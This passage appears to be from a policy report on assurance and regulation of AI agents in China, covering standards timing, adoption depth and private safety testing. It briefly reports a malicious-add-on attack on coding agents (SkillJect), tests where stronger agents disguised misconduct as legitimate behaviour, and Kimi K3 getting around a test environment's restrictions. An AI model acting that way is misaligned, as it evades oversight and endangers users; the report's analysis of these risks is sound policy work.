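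The main weakness of this reading is that China's standard doesn't exist yet. Three sets of binding requirements are due within about a month. The EU's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring start on 2 December 2027, China's standard should be finished around 27 December, and Illinois's audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. They cover different things, so none can replace another, but China's lead in timing is small and could disappear if the drafting runs late. The standard also focuses on public products, so it may not cover an invoice agent that a company builds for its own use.

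The identity scheme is also small. The organisers had issued a little over 2,000 codes by 21 July, according to etnet's *智能體互聯國家標準應用推進* (2026). That would be enough for about 25 factories with as many agents as ZTE's in Nanjing.

China appears to enforce binding AI rules once it has them. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI that year for breaking its labelling rules. A strict standard for agents could therefore change what companies sell. Tse's reading would be much weaker if no standard were finished by the end of 2027, or if the final version let developers certify their own agents without outside testing.

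### Most use is too shallow for a large gap

Zhong Xinlong of the China Center for Information Industry Development told Xinhua that companies have yet to see widespread returns, and he cites unreliability and security risks as limits on agents' use. His evidence supports an argument, though he didn't make it himself, that the lack of assurance is harmless. If companies don't trust agents with important work, their caution limits the damage while regulators catch up. On this reading, much of the use counted in the adoption figures needs little checking.

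The surveys support the premise, since most firms that have agents don't yet use them at scale. But low returns don't make an agent safe, because an agent that often makes mistakes is both less profitable and more likely to do harm, even in simple work like the file-sorting that went wrong in Shanghai.

Even a brief trial of a coding agent can expose a company to attack if an employee tries a malicious add-on. In a study called SkillJect, researchers hid malicious code in the add-ons' helper scripts and put innocent-looking instructions in the documentation. According to AI Safety in China, the attack succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for a cruder version.

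Averages can also hide heavy use. The supply-chain operations at ZTE's Nanjing base use more than 9 billion tokens a day. In Hangzhou, the entrepreneur Zhang Qianchao uses around 80 agents, about as many as ZTE has at its base, to run an online business selling custom baseball caps. A survey of firms would count each business once. Xinhua doesn't describe how Zhang checks his agents, but a business that small is unlikely to have a security team.

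This protection is also likely to weaken as agents improve. If unreliability keeps agents out of core work, better agents will be given more of that work. Their failures may then be harder to notice. AI Safety in China describes tests by a team around Fudan University in which weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to disguise their misconduct as legitimate behaviour.

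The best evidence against the shallow-use reading would be a count of the permissions agents hold. If a cloud company found that most of the agents its customers use for "general assistance" could send email, delete files or make payments without approval, the use would be shallow only in the sense that the tasks were simple.

### Firms do more than they publish

Companies may test their agents and report failures to regulators or customers without telling the public. Staufer and colleagues allow for this possibility, and MIIT's November notice makes it more plausible, because the notice directs much of the evidence to the government. According to 天极网's *工信部为智能体终端立规*, manufacturers must file their upgrade plans and reports with MIIT, and CAICT and testing institutes are to build a database of agent versions and the devices they work with. Users are promised only a list of compatible devices.

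A company could also follow several other Chinese arrangements and still have an empty entry in the AI Agent Index. The April rules on human-like AI services require security assessments and algorithm filings, according to Xinhua. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, The Straits Times reports. The signatories of November's self-discipline convention promised to assess risks, monitor their agents and cut them off automatically when they behave abnormally, according to 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). The audit of Comet, which stayed unpublished for months, is an example of safety work that outsiders couldn't see.

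But companies' private records have not always been reassuring when outsiders later learned what was in them. OpenAI's showed alerts that staff had misjudged, and Anthropic's contained break-ins that the company had missed. These cases became known because something had gone wrong, so they aren't a fair sample. They do show that private records can be worse than the public ones as well as better.

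Some failures also become known without the developer's help. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AISI. Moonshot didn't respond when Reuters asked about it, according to Outlook India. Moonshot may have reported the behaviour to Chinese authorities, but a foreign company considering Kimi K3 for an agent would have learned of it from the British test.

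Private reporting also informs only those who receive the reports. MIIT could use its files to block an unsafe upgrade to a phone agent, protecting customers who never see the evidence. But a company choosing an invoice agent gets no such protection and can't weigh test results that the vendor keeps to itself.

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may provide the first broad check on this reading. If the published summaries describe thorough, previously undisclosed tests of agents, public documents understate what firms do. If the auditors find few tests beyond those already published, the lack of public evidence would mostly reflect a lack of testing, at least for these developers.
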